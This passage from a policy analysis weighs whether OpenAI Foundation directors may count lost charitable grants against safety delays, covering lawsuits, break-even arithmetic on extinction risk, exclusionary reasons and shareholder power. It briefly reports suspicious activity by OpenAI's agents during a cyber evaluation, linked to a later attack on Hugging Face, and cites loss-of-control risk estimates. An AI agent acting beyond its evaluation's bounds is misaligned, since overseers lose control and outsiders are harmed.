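The lawsuit is about testing, but Bonta could bring the same legal claims over a refusal to delay a release, and he could win without proving why the SSC made its decision. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties. International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts the requested penalty at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations,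 but $2.5 billion if it found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each one. The Foundation would pay its share from the money it has for grants, so carelessness about safety can also reduce grants.

Other officials are investigating OpenAI. Delaware's Department of Justice has served its own subpoena on the company, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. At least eight other states had already sued over harm they say ChatGPT has done to its users. The Florida Attorney General's Office names the Foundation as a defendant in its complaint, under consumer protection and common law, so even a state that doesn't supervise the Foundation as a charity may take it to court.

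### Legal risk and other pressure

Directors face more legal risk if they refuse a safety delay in order to protect grants than if they delay a model for safety. A rule requires them to ignore the money, so a director who delays in good faith can cite it, while one who refuses because of the money may have broken it. The officials who negotiated the rule are already investigating the company. Still, the personal risk to a director who refuses is modest, because California's lawsuit names the organizations and not their directors, and her reasons would be hard to prove.

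Investors and staff can pressure directors without a legal claim. After the nonprofit's board fired Altman in 2023, a majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned, as KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025) recounts. He was back within days. Employees who own shares might react just as strongly to a safety delay that reduced their wealth, though the 2023 dispute was not about one. Others would push for a delay. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former employees who warn of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control.

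Investors who dislike a delay can offer less for new shares or refuse to buy any, and they need neither legal standing nor evidence. OpenAI was still trying to close a funding round in early December, so its directors may fear losing investment more than a lawsuit they would probably win. A stock market listing would increase this pressure, because the share price could fall within minutes of an announcement. But investors may also offer less for a company that several states are suing, which gives directors a commercial reason to be careful.

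## Weighing lost grants against the harm a delay prevents

Even if the law let directors count lost grants when deciding on a safety delay, they would still have to compare the good those grants would have done with the expected harm the delay would prevent. The delay is worthwhile if the expected harm is greater. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people has an expected harm of ten deaths.

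### A break-even calculation

If all of OpenAI's income arrived six months late, the Foundation's stake would lose $18 billion. Assuming the Foundation would have spent all of it on grants that save one life for every $5,000, those grants would have saved 3.6 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people, would kill about 2,300 times as many. The delay would therefore save as many lives in expectation as the lost grants if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by 1 in 2,300, or about 0.043 percentage points.

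The best charities do save lives at about this price. GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective charities, gives four estimates in *Our Top Charities*, based on grants from 2022 to 2024. They range from $3,500 per life for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for mosquito nets. *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?*, a forum post, quotes Gates as saying that his foundation normally saves lives for $2,000 or $3,000 each.

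Nobody could spend $18 billion at these prices in a single year. GiveWell directed $427 million to such programs in 2025 and expects to direct about $1 billion in 2026. Spending the $18 billion over 20 years, at $900 million a year, is more realistic. But the Foundation has not promised to fund mosquito nets, and its health grants go largely to research, which might cost far more per life saved, or far less if it led to a cure. At the Foundation's current rate of giving, only about $1.4 billion of the lost grants would have been made in the next 20 years.

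Each row of the table after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Lives the grants would have saved | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.6 million | 0.043 percentage points |
| A life costs $2,000 | 9 million | 0.11 points |
| A life costs $3,500 | 5.1 million | 0.062 points |
| A life costs $5,500 | 3.3 million | 0.039 points |
| A life costs $50,000 | 360,000 | 0.0043 points |
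| The Foundation spends only $1.4 billion | 280,000 | 0.0034 points |
| The catastrophe kills 100 million people | 3.6 million | 3.6 points |
| The catastrophe kills 10 million people | 3.6 million | 36 points |
| The catastrophe kills 1 million people | 3.6 million | Can't break even |

The break-even point also depends on counting all lives equally. GiveWell's programs mostly save young children, who might each gain 60 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the average person's remaining life expectancy at about 40 years. If directors counted years instead of lives, the break-even point would rise by half, to about 0.065 points. If they also counted people not yet born, it would be far lower, because extinction would prevent them all from being born.

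### When the grants would win

The forgone-grants argument has some force against delays with very small safety benefits. Suppose the SSC thinks that six more months of work would cut the chance of a cyberattack that kills 10,000 hospital patients from 2% to 1%. The delay would save 100 lives on average, while the grants could have saved 3.6 million. Even if the Foundation would have spent only $1.4 billion of the lost money, a delay that cut the risk of a disaster by one percentage point would save as many lives as the grants only if that disaster would kill 28 million people.

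If the danger is human extinction, the 0.043-point reduction in risk needed to break even may be easy to achieve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper, collects several estimates of the danger from AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Amodei put the chance of something going badly wrong for civilization at 10–25%. If the chance of extinction were 10%, a delay would have to remove only about 1/230 of that risk to break even. At 0.1%, it would have to remove more than two-fifths of the risk, and at 0.01%, even removing all of it would not be enough.

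Much of the disagreement about lost grants is therefore a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. In discussing charity in general, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that doubts about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe may make poverty and global health more attractive causes.

Bengio's and Amodei's estimates, however, cover the danger from AI as a whole, and a six-month delay at one company can affect only part of it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) argues that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection. In his model, a pause stops the danger from building stronger AI systems, but existing systems remain dangerous while people use them.

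In one scenario, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months, removing about three-quarters of it in six months. Gan based this scenario on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If OpenAI spent the six months serving more customers instead, the delay might do very little to reduce the danger.

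Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios that delaying superintelligence would give society longer to prepare. For example, a hospital could repair its computer systems before criminals had a better tool for attacking them.

The break-even calculation leaves out what people lose when the technology's own benefits are postponed. Bostrom includes this loss, but only for people already alive. He finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, and that not waiting is generally best when the initial risk is low.

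### Money that passes to rivals

Charity may not lose the full $18 billion. If a customer who can't buy OpenAI's new model pays Google instead, Google's owners become richer and may give some of the money away. Suppose rivals' owners gained $12 billion and gave a quarter of it to equally good causes. Charity would then lose $15 billion overall, and the break-even point would fall to 0.036 points. The Foundation is supposed to benefit all of humanity, so its directors have no reason to prefer that its own grants, rather than someone else's, save a child from malaria.

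How much this matters depends on what the rivals' owners do with their gains, which OpenAI's directors can't control. The delay would also prevent little harm if customers switched to a rival's model that is just as dangerous. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country's closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. OpenAI's American competitors could probably catch up sooner. A director who counts the grants that rivals' owners might make should also count the possible harm from rivals' models.

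### Sums that rest on guesses

Nobody can measure a change of 0.043 percentage points in the chance of human extinction. The value of the grants is uncertain too. GiveWell (2017) describes its own estimates as often "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally. In 2011 it checked a published estimate of a health program's cost-effectiveness and found errors that had skewed the figure by a factor of about 100. An error that large in the cost per life would move the break-even change in extinction risk to 4.3 percentage points or to 0.0004.

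But directors have to decide even when they don't know the numbers. If they reject the delay in the original example because of lost grants, they are acting as if it would cut the risk by less than 0.043 points. They also don't need an exact estimate. If careful estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 points, the delay would be worthwhile at either end, but a range of 0.001 to 1 point would not settle the question.

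Uncertainty about whether a delay reduces risk at all is harder to deal with, since a delay might let a less careful company take the lead. Suppose a director sees a 60% chance that the delay would lower the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance that it would raise the risk by the same amount. On average, the delay lowers the risk by 0.02 points, less than half of what it needs to break even. The severity of extinction does not help her case, because the delay might also cause extinction. She needs a reason to think the delay would work, such as a particular safeguard that engineers could finish in six months.

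### Endangering the people a charity serves

Comparing numbers of lives can also seem like the wrong way to decide. Suppose a charity owns a car company and learns that faulty brakes will kill 50 people. A recall would cost $10 million, money that could save 2,000 children from malaria. Most people would still expect the charity to recall the cars. By the same reasoning, the Foundation should not fund good works by exposing its own beneficiaries to a dangerous model. Delaying the model would mean failing to help some people, which many philosophers consider less serious than endangering others.

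Barry and Cullity (2021) discuss a similar question about carbon offsets, which is whether someone may impose an excessive risk if she also reduces risk by the same amount. They think that sequestering, such as removing the carbon dioxide one has emitted, often makes the original act permissible, but that forestalling, such as preventing someone else's emissions, usually doesn't.

On this view, mosquito nets would be a poor offset for a dangerous AI model because they don't reduce the danger it creates. A grant that protected hospitals from attacks the model made possible would be closer to sequestering. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, doubts that the distinction matters as much as Barry and Cullity think.

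Someone who wants to release the model could answer that the poorest people have the strongest claim to aid. *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* (2016) argues that a person who has wrongly put well-off people at risk may sometimes have more reason to save lives from malaria than to compensate them. But that argument concerns what she should do after imposing the risk, so it doesn't show that she may impose it to pay for malaria prevention.

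At the break-even point, the grants save as many lives as the release is expected to take, but they do not benefit everyone equally. A child in northern Nigeria might gain more from them than she loses from the extra risk, while a healthy adult in Norway might get only the risk. Contractualists, who ask which principles people could reasonably reject, disagree about such cases. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that what we owe people harmed by risky but useful activities depends on how contractualists treat risk. If they judge an action by each person's prospects beforehand, the Norwegian has a stronger complaint than the Nigerian child.

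An absolute ban on endangering beneficiaries would go too far, because it would stop a charity from running ambulances, which sometimes hit pedestrians. A director could instead give extra weight to deaths that OpenAI helps to cause. If she counted each as ten times as bad as a death that a grant could have prevented, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify an $18 billion delay would fall to 0.0043 percentage points. This weighting would still not justify the delay if it saved 100 hospital patients on average. To defend it in that case, she would have to treat the ban as close to absolute or reject the generous assumptions about grants.

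### Why a rule might exclude a good reason

Even if lost grants are a valid reason against a delay, the directors may be the wrong people to weigh them, because they want the Foundation's programs to succeed and most of them also sit on the company's board. A rule against considering the grants can give the directors what Raz called an exclusionary reason, in this case a reason to disregard the grants even though they matter.

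Raz gives the example of Colin, who promises his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when deciding about the boy's education. Kiesewetter (2024) works through the case in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*. Suppose a private school would be better for the boy, but a state school would let Colin leave his job and write a book. Without the promise, the book might be reason enough to choose the state school, but the promise requires Colin to ignore the book, however much it matters to him. The promise doesn't make the book less valuable, so he may still regret not writing it. Directors could regret lost grants in the same way.

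Raz also describes Ann, who receives a complicated investment offer late at night and must answer by midnight. She is too tired and upset to trust her judgment, so she has a reason not to act on it, even if the investment is a good one. A director who wants to protect the Foundation's money has a similar reason to distrust her calculation. She can't correct for her bias because she doesn't know how large it is.

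Suppose half of the delays that the SSC considers would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and the other half by 0.02, and each would mean losing grants that could have saved 3.6 million lives. Impartial directors would count the lost grants and approve only the more useful delays. Directors who ignored the grants would approve every delay, and each of the less useful ones would, on average, lead to about 1.9 million more deaths than it prevented.

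Suppose biased directors count the grants and convince themselves that every delay is only a third as useful as it really is. They would reject every delay, and each time they rejected a more useful one, about 4.7 million lives would be lost on balance. In this example, excluding the grants is better than letting biased directors weigh them, unless the less useful delays are more than about 2.4 times as common as the more useful ones.

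Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, thinks that cases like Ann's are not the most important ones, because she could decide after a night's sleep. He emphasizes decisions that by their nature exclude some reasons. For example, a teacher should not consider how she feels about a student when she grades an exam, and a financial adviser should not let his own "pecuniary interests" affect his advice.

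If bias is the only reason to exclude lost grants, the Foundation could ask outside experts with no stake in OpenAI to do the calculation and count the grants. But if money has no place in a safety decision, the experts should ignore the grants too. The mission-only rule fits the second explanation better because it makes no exception for impartial people. However, leaving out that exception also makes the rule harder to evade, since directors would have an incentive to claim they were impartial.

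Some philosophers doubt that exclusionary reasons are needed. Kiesewetter argues that people should do whatever the balance of all their reasons supports, and Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that exclusionary reasons are never necessary in deliberation. A director who agreed with them could still follow the mission-only rule, because the danger of a self-serving mistake is an ordinary reason to follow it. But she might be more willing to break the rule if the lost grants were large enough.

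Raz thought exclusion had limits. Faggion (2025) explains in *Promises as protected reasons* that Colin's promise can exclude his own interests and convenience but not considerations of justice, so he can't kidnap someone to pay the school fees. People who might die without a grant have far more at stake than convenience, so ignoring them is harder to justify. But unlike the kidnapper's victim, they usually have no right to the money.

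## Whether the Foundation acts like one more investor

One reason to keep lost grants out of safety decisions is the suspicion that the Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI's shares, will think like any other large stockholder. Microsoft owns almost the same amount, so it is the natural comparison. If the Foundation and Microsoft would make the same decision about every dangerous model, it would hardly matter that the Foundation is a charity.

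People who liken the Foundation to Microsoft may mean that the two have the same financial interest, the same overall interest, or that they behave alike. Shareholdings and contracts can show whether both gain and lose money from the same events. Comparing their overall interests also requires knowing whom each exists to serve. Behavior is the hardest to compare, because the only useful evidence comes from decisions in which safety conflicted with raising the share price.

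### The financial interest

After the recapitalization, the Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI Group, worth $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, which it valued at about $135 billion in a statement reposted by invest24. Microsoft's share fell to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch. Microsoft did not explain the fall, but OpenAI had issued many new shares in the meantime.

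If those shares diluted the Foundation as much as they diluted Microsoft, and the Foundation neither bought nor sold any, it now owns about 23% of OpenAI. At the March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth $196 billion, which is consistent with what Not For Private Gain estimated in September, close to $200 billion.

In early November OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At that valuation Microsoft's shares would be worth about $300 billion and the Foundation's about $290 billion.

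A fall in the share price costs the Foundation and an investor like Microsoft the same proportion of their stakes. The six-month delay that cost the Foundation $18 billion in the earlier example would cost Microsoft, with its 24% stake, about $17 billion.

The Foundation would lose far more than Microsoft relative to everything else it owns. Microsoft made a profit of $36.6 billion in the quarter to September 2026, so it could earn back $17 billion in about six weeks. The Foundation owns little besides its OpenAI shares and its right to further shares. Based on wealth alone, it has more reason than Microsoft to worry about the share price.

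Microsoft also earns money from OpenAI in ways that the Foundation doesn't. Infobae reports that Microsoft's commercial agreements with OpenAI brought in $10 billion in that quarter, almost 11% of its total sales. This included payments for cloud computing and a share of OpenAI's revenue. Under an April 2026 agreement, OpenAI must keep paying the revenue share until 2030, up to a cap. TechCrunch put the share at 20%, which neither company has confirmed. Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a revenue share in return, according to trend's *OpenAI beendet exklusive Partnerschaft mit Microsoft*.

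Microsoft did not say how the $10 billion was divided. If OpenAI's run rate rose from a little under $30 billion to about $50 billion during the quarter, its revenue for those three months was about $10 billion, and 20% of that is $2 billion. Most of the remaining $8 billion in Microsoft's figure was probably payment for computing.

A safety delay would affect these two kinds of income differently. If it cost OpenAI $5 billion in sales, Microsoft would receive $1 billion less from its revenue share. Microsoft might recover that later, but not if the sales moved past 2030, when the payments end. If the payments were going to reach the cap anyway, Microsoft would receive the same total later.

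Computing is different, because OpenAI has to pay for it whether it serves customers or tests safeguards with it. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A delay that filled Microsoft's data centers with safety tests could lower the value of Microsoft's shares in OpenAI while barely affecting its cloud sales. The Foundation also holds shares in OpenAI, but it has no cloud income to offset a fall in their value.

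Microsoft also has a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products. Not For Private Gain notes that the licence excluded AGI before the recapitalization but no longer does. If OpenAI holds a model back, Microsoft may have to postpone products built on it. But the companies also compete, and a business tired of waiting for OpenAI's new model might buy something from Microsoft instead.

The two holders therefore have nearly the same interest in the share price, but not the same financial interest in a delay.

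### The overall interest

Microsoft's directors owe loyalty to Microsoft and its stockholders, while the Foundation's directors owe theirs to the mission and to humanity. The table lists the main differences between Microsoft and the Foundation as OpenAI shareholders.

| | The Foundation | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI Group in October 2025 | About 26% | About 27% |
| Latest share | Not public; perhaps 23% | 24% in September 2026 |
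| Other benefits from OpenAI | Free staff and resources | Cloud sales and a share of revenue |
| Use of OpenAI's technology | Access for the sake of the mission | A licence to build products |
| Power over the company's board | Appoints all directors and can remove them | Can vote with other stockholders to remove some |
| Whom it serves | All of humanity | Its own stockholders |

Suppose a delay would lower OpenAI's value by $10 billion and prevent cyberattacks that would cost hospitals and other outsiders $30 billion. Suppose also that OpenAI would never have to pay for the damage. Microsoft would lose $2.4 billion on its shares. It might still support the delay, perhaps because the attacks would exploit flaws in its own software, but it would not have to treat the hospitals' losses as its own.

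The Foundation would lose about $2.3 billion, but the people it serves would avoid $30 billion of damage. OpenAI's stockholders are part of humanity too, so their $10 billion loss counts. Subtracting it still leaves people $20 billion better off.

Someone who thinks the interests are the same could reply that directors who oversee $290 billion in OpenAI shares, and plan to use the money to cure diseases, will come to believe that whatever is good for the company is good for humanity. That may be true, but how the directors will behave doesn't change whom they are supposed to serve.

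### The directors' other loyalties

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors have to consider investors' returns when they approve a budget for OpenAI Group, but put the mission first when they meet as the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how directors handle conflicts between the two roles and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. A board that relied on the company's lawyers might hear mainly about the risks of upsetting investors.

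Several directors also run or own stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a software company that *OpenAI Report Card* describes as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". David Vélez and Robin Vince, two finance executives who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Altman has a personal stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. He has more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. D'Angelo owns shares in the chip company Cerebras.

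These interests differ. A supplier such as Cerebras gains when OpenAI builds more data centers, even if the expansion is bad for OpenAI's stockholders. A customer wants low prices, which stockholders usually don't. But a customer waiting for a better model and a supplier waiting for orders could both be unhappy about a long delay, so their interests on delays may match Microsoft's.

If directors opposed a delay for such reasons, they would be acting for themselves or their own companies rather than to fund the Foundation's grants. Selling the Foundation's ordinary shares would remove its financial reason to oppose a delay, but Altman would still own his stake in Helion. Directors with outside interests could instead leave the room when the board discusses decisions that affect those interests.

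The company's board decides which of its own directors count as independent. Not For Private Gain points out that Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the others are all independent on a narrow definition. But it argues that most of them have ties close enough to affect their judgment when the mission conflicts with profit.

Taylor's description of the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" also suggests an investor's view. Many foundations own shares only to pay for grants and let managers run the companies. If Taylor, the Foundation's chair, sees it the same way, he may not expect it to interfere much with OpenAI's decisions.

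But the question was only about staff, and the SSC consists of directors, so his answer doesn't rule out an active committee. The hiring record is more worrying. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to run its grant programs, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked full time on overseeing the company. Part-time directors without staff would depend heavily on what OpenAI's managers chose to tell them.

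This could make the Foundation resemble an investor even if no director cared about the share price. Most stockholders don't investigate how a company tests its products. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cyber evaluation on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier problems. If nobody had, the committee would have been silent because it lacked information, not because it was protecting the Foundation's stake.

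### What the safety committee has done

Kolter testified that the SSC had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. This is the main evidence that the Foundation does more than an ordinary investor would. Microsoft has no comparable power to stop a release.

But a sensible investor would sometimes want a delay too, because an accident can cost stockholders more than waiting a few weeks. The delays would show that the committee behaves differently from an investor only if its members expected them to cost more than they saved. OpenAI has not disclosed what either delay cost.

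The lack of pushback is also ambiguous. OpenAI's managers may respect the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays they could easily accept. We could learn little from a three-day delay for more test results about what happens when a delay costs $18 billion. A record of releases that the committee considered stopping but approved would be just as useful, but OpenAI has not published one.

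Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. Not For Private Gain wrote its September report before the announcement, and so criticized OpenAI for not naming a second director who served only the Foundation. The rest of its criticism, about staff and business ties, still applies.

The OpenAI Foundation notes that Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He also advises the US government on AI, and in that job he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

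In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described the company in terms few investors would use. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He listed "slowing development as necessary" among the things developers could do about it.

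Christiano doesn't claim that loss of control would kill everyone, but if it would, a delay that cost the Foundation $18 billion would reach the earlier break-even point by removing only about one-hundredth of the 4% risk. He warns that his numbers are subjective, and like Bengio's and Amodei's, they cover the danger from AI as a whole.

*OpenAI Report Card* presents the appointment as the least OpenAI could do. The agreement with California's attorney general required a second director who served only the Foundation by late October, and OpenAI met the deadline with about six weeks to spare, during a public uproar about the Hugging Face attack. But the agreement did not specify who the director had to be, so the board could have picked a hospital executive with no views on AI. Instead, it picked someone who had publicly warned about the dangers of what OpenAI was building.

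Others doubt that he will stay independent. A commenter replying to *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* on the forum LessWrong wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to "behave in low-integrity ways". Christiano asked people to judge OpenAI by results they could check from outside. They can't yet apply that test to him because the SSC doesn't publish its decisions.

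### How stockholders can remove directors

The only formal way for Microsoft and other investors to push back is to remove directors of OpenAI Group by a two-thirds vote. They can remove at most a third of the board each year, which is three directors if the board consists of the nine people who also sit on the Foundation's. They would need a second year to remove a majority, and the Foundation would choose every replacement.

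Investors would also struggle to gather enough votes to remove a director. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes a 23% holding against the removal, investors need about 87% of the remaining votes. They could not reach that share without Microsoft, because everyone other than Microsoft and the Foundation owns only 53% of the shares. Microsoft could therefore protect a director whom other investors wanted to punish for a delay, or supply the missing votes.

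This power doesn't extend to Kolter or Christiano, who have no seats on the company's board. A director who lost her seat there could stay on the Foundation's board and the SSC, so investors can't use the vote to change the committee's membership. Investors could still frighten directors who value their seats on the company's board, which may be among the better-known jobs in business.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

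OpenAI's investors had no such vote in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Within days it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and any employees who wanted to follow them. Other investors pressed for Altman's return. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Employees also had their own money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion.

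OpenAI agreed to take Altman back less than a week after dismissing him. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat, and Taylor became chair.

These events show that a board can have full legal control and still be unable to carry out a decision. Microsoft could influence the outcome without votes because it could offer the employees jobs and computing power, so the directors risked being left in charge of a company with almost no staff. Microsoft would still have some of this power if its holding shrank to 10%.

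The events of 2023 do not show that the nonprofit acted like an investor. Its equity was worth very little compared with today's stake, and the directors began by firing Sam Altman, which most investors hated. They later gave way because of what other people might do, not because a lower share price would have reduced the charity's grants. The Foundation's present stake gives its directors another reason to avoid such a crisis, but we can't tell from the 2023 case how strong that reason is.

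The dispute was not about delaying a model either. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to review the dismissal, found that the previous board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Even on her account, the board acted because it distrusted Altman, not to hold back a particular product.

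Employees would probably react less strongly to a delay. Firing a popular chief executive is personal and may be permanent, while a model that the SSC holds back for six months will usually still be released. OpenAI paused training and shelved a release in 2026, and no revolt on the scale of 2023 became public, but its managers supported those decisions. If the committee overruled Altman on a model that he badly wanted to release, employees might take his side again.

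### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed the first papers for a stock market listing. It said it might wait to list because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

Once the shares had a daily price, directors would see the Foundation's loss and might find it harder to ignore, even though the same loss would exist without a daily price. Newspapers could also report that a safety decision had cost the charity $5 billion in an afternoon, whether or not any grant depended on the money.

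The Foundation would also own a smaller percentage if OpenAI issued new shares. If OpenAI sold one new share for every ten existing ones, the Foundation's stake would fall from 23% to about 21% and Microsoft's from 24% to about 22%. Investors would still need Microsoft's votes to reach the two-thirds required to remove a director over the Foundation's objection. But if Microsoft then sold its shares to the public, stockholders other than the Foundation would own 79% and could reach two-thirds without Microsoft.

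The Class N shares and the SSC's contract with the company matter more than these percentages. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both will stay in force after a listing. Investors may ask for changes, since some won't want to buy shares in a company whose products a charity can stop. The Foundation could veto those changes.

A listing would also make it easier to compare the Foundation with Microsoft. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* notes that OpenAI must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. American rules require these statements to list the largest stockholders and describe significant deals with directors, so OpenAI's would probably reveal the Foundation's exact percentage and more about the directors' business ties. Ten state attorneys general have already asked the Securities and Exchange Commission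 to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

Finally, the Foundation could sell shares more easily. If it sold half of its $250 billion stake and bought a broad mix of other investments, the six-month delay would cost it about $9 billion instead of $18 billion, and it would have much less in common with Microsoft. But its holding would fall from 23% to 11.5%, leaving it with fewer votes to protect careful directors. Investors could then remove a director with about 75% of the other stockholders' votes instead of 87%.
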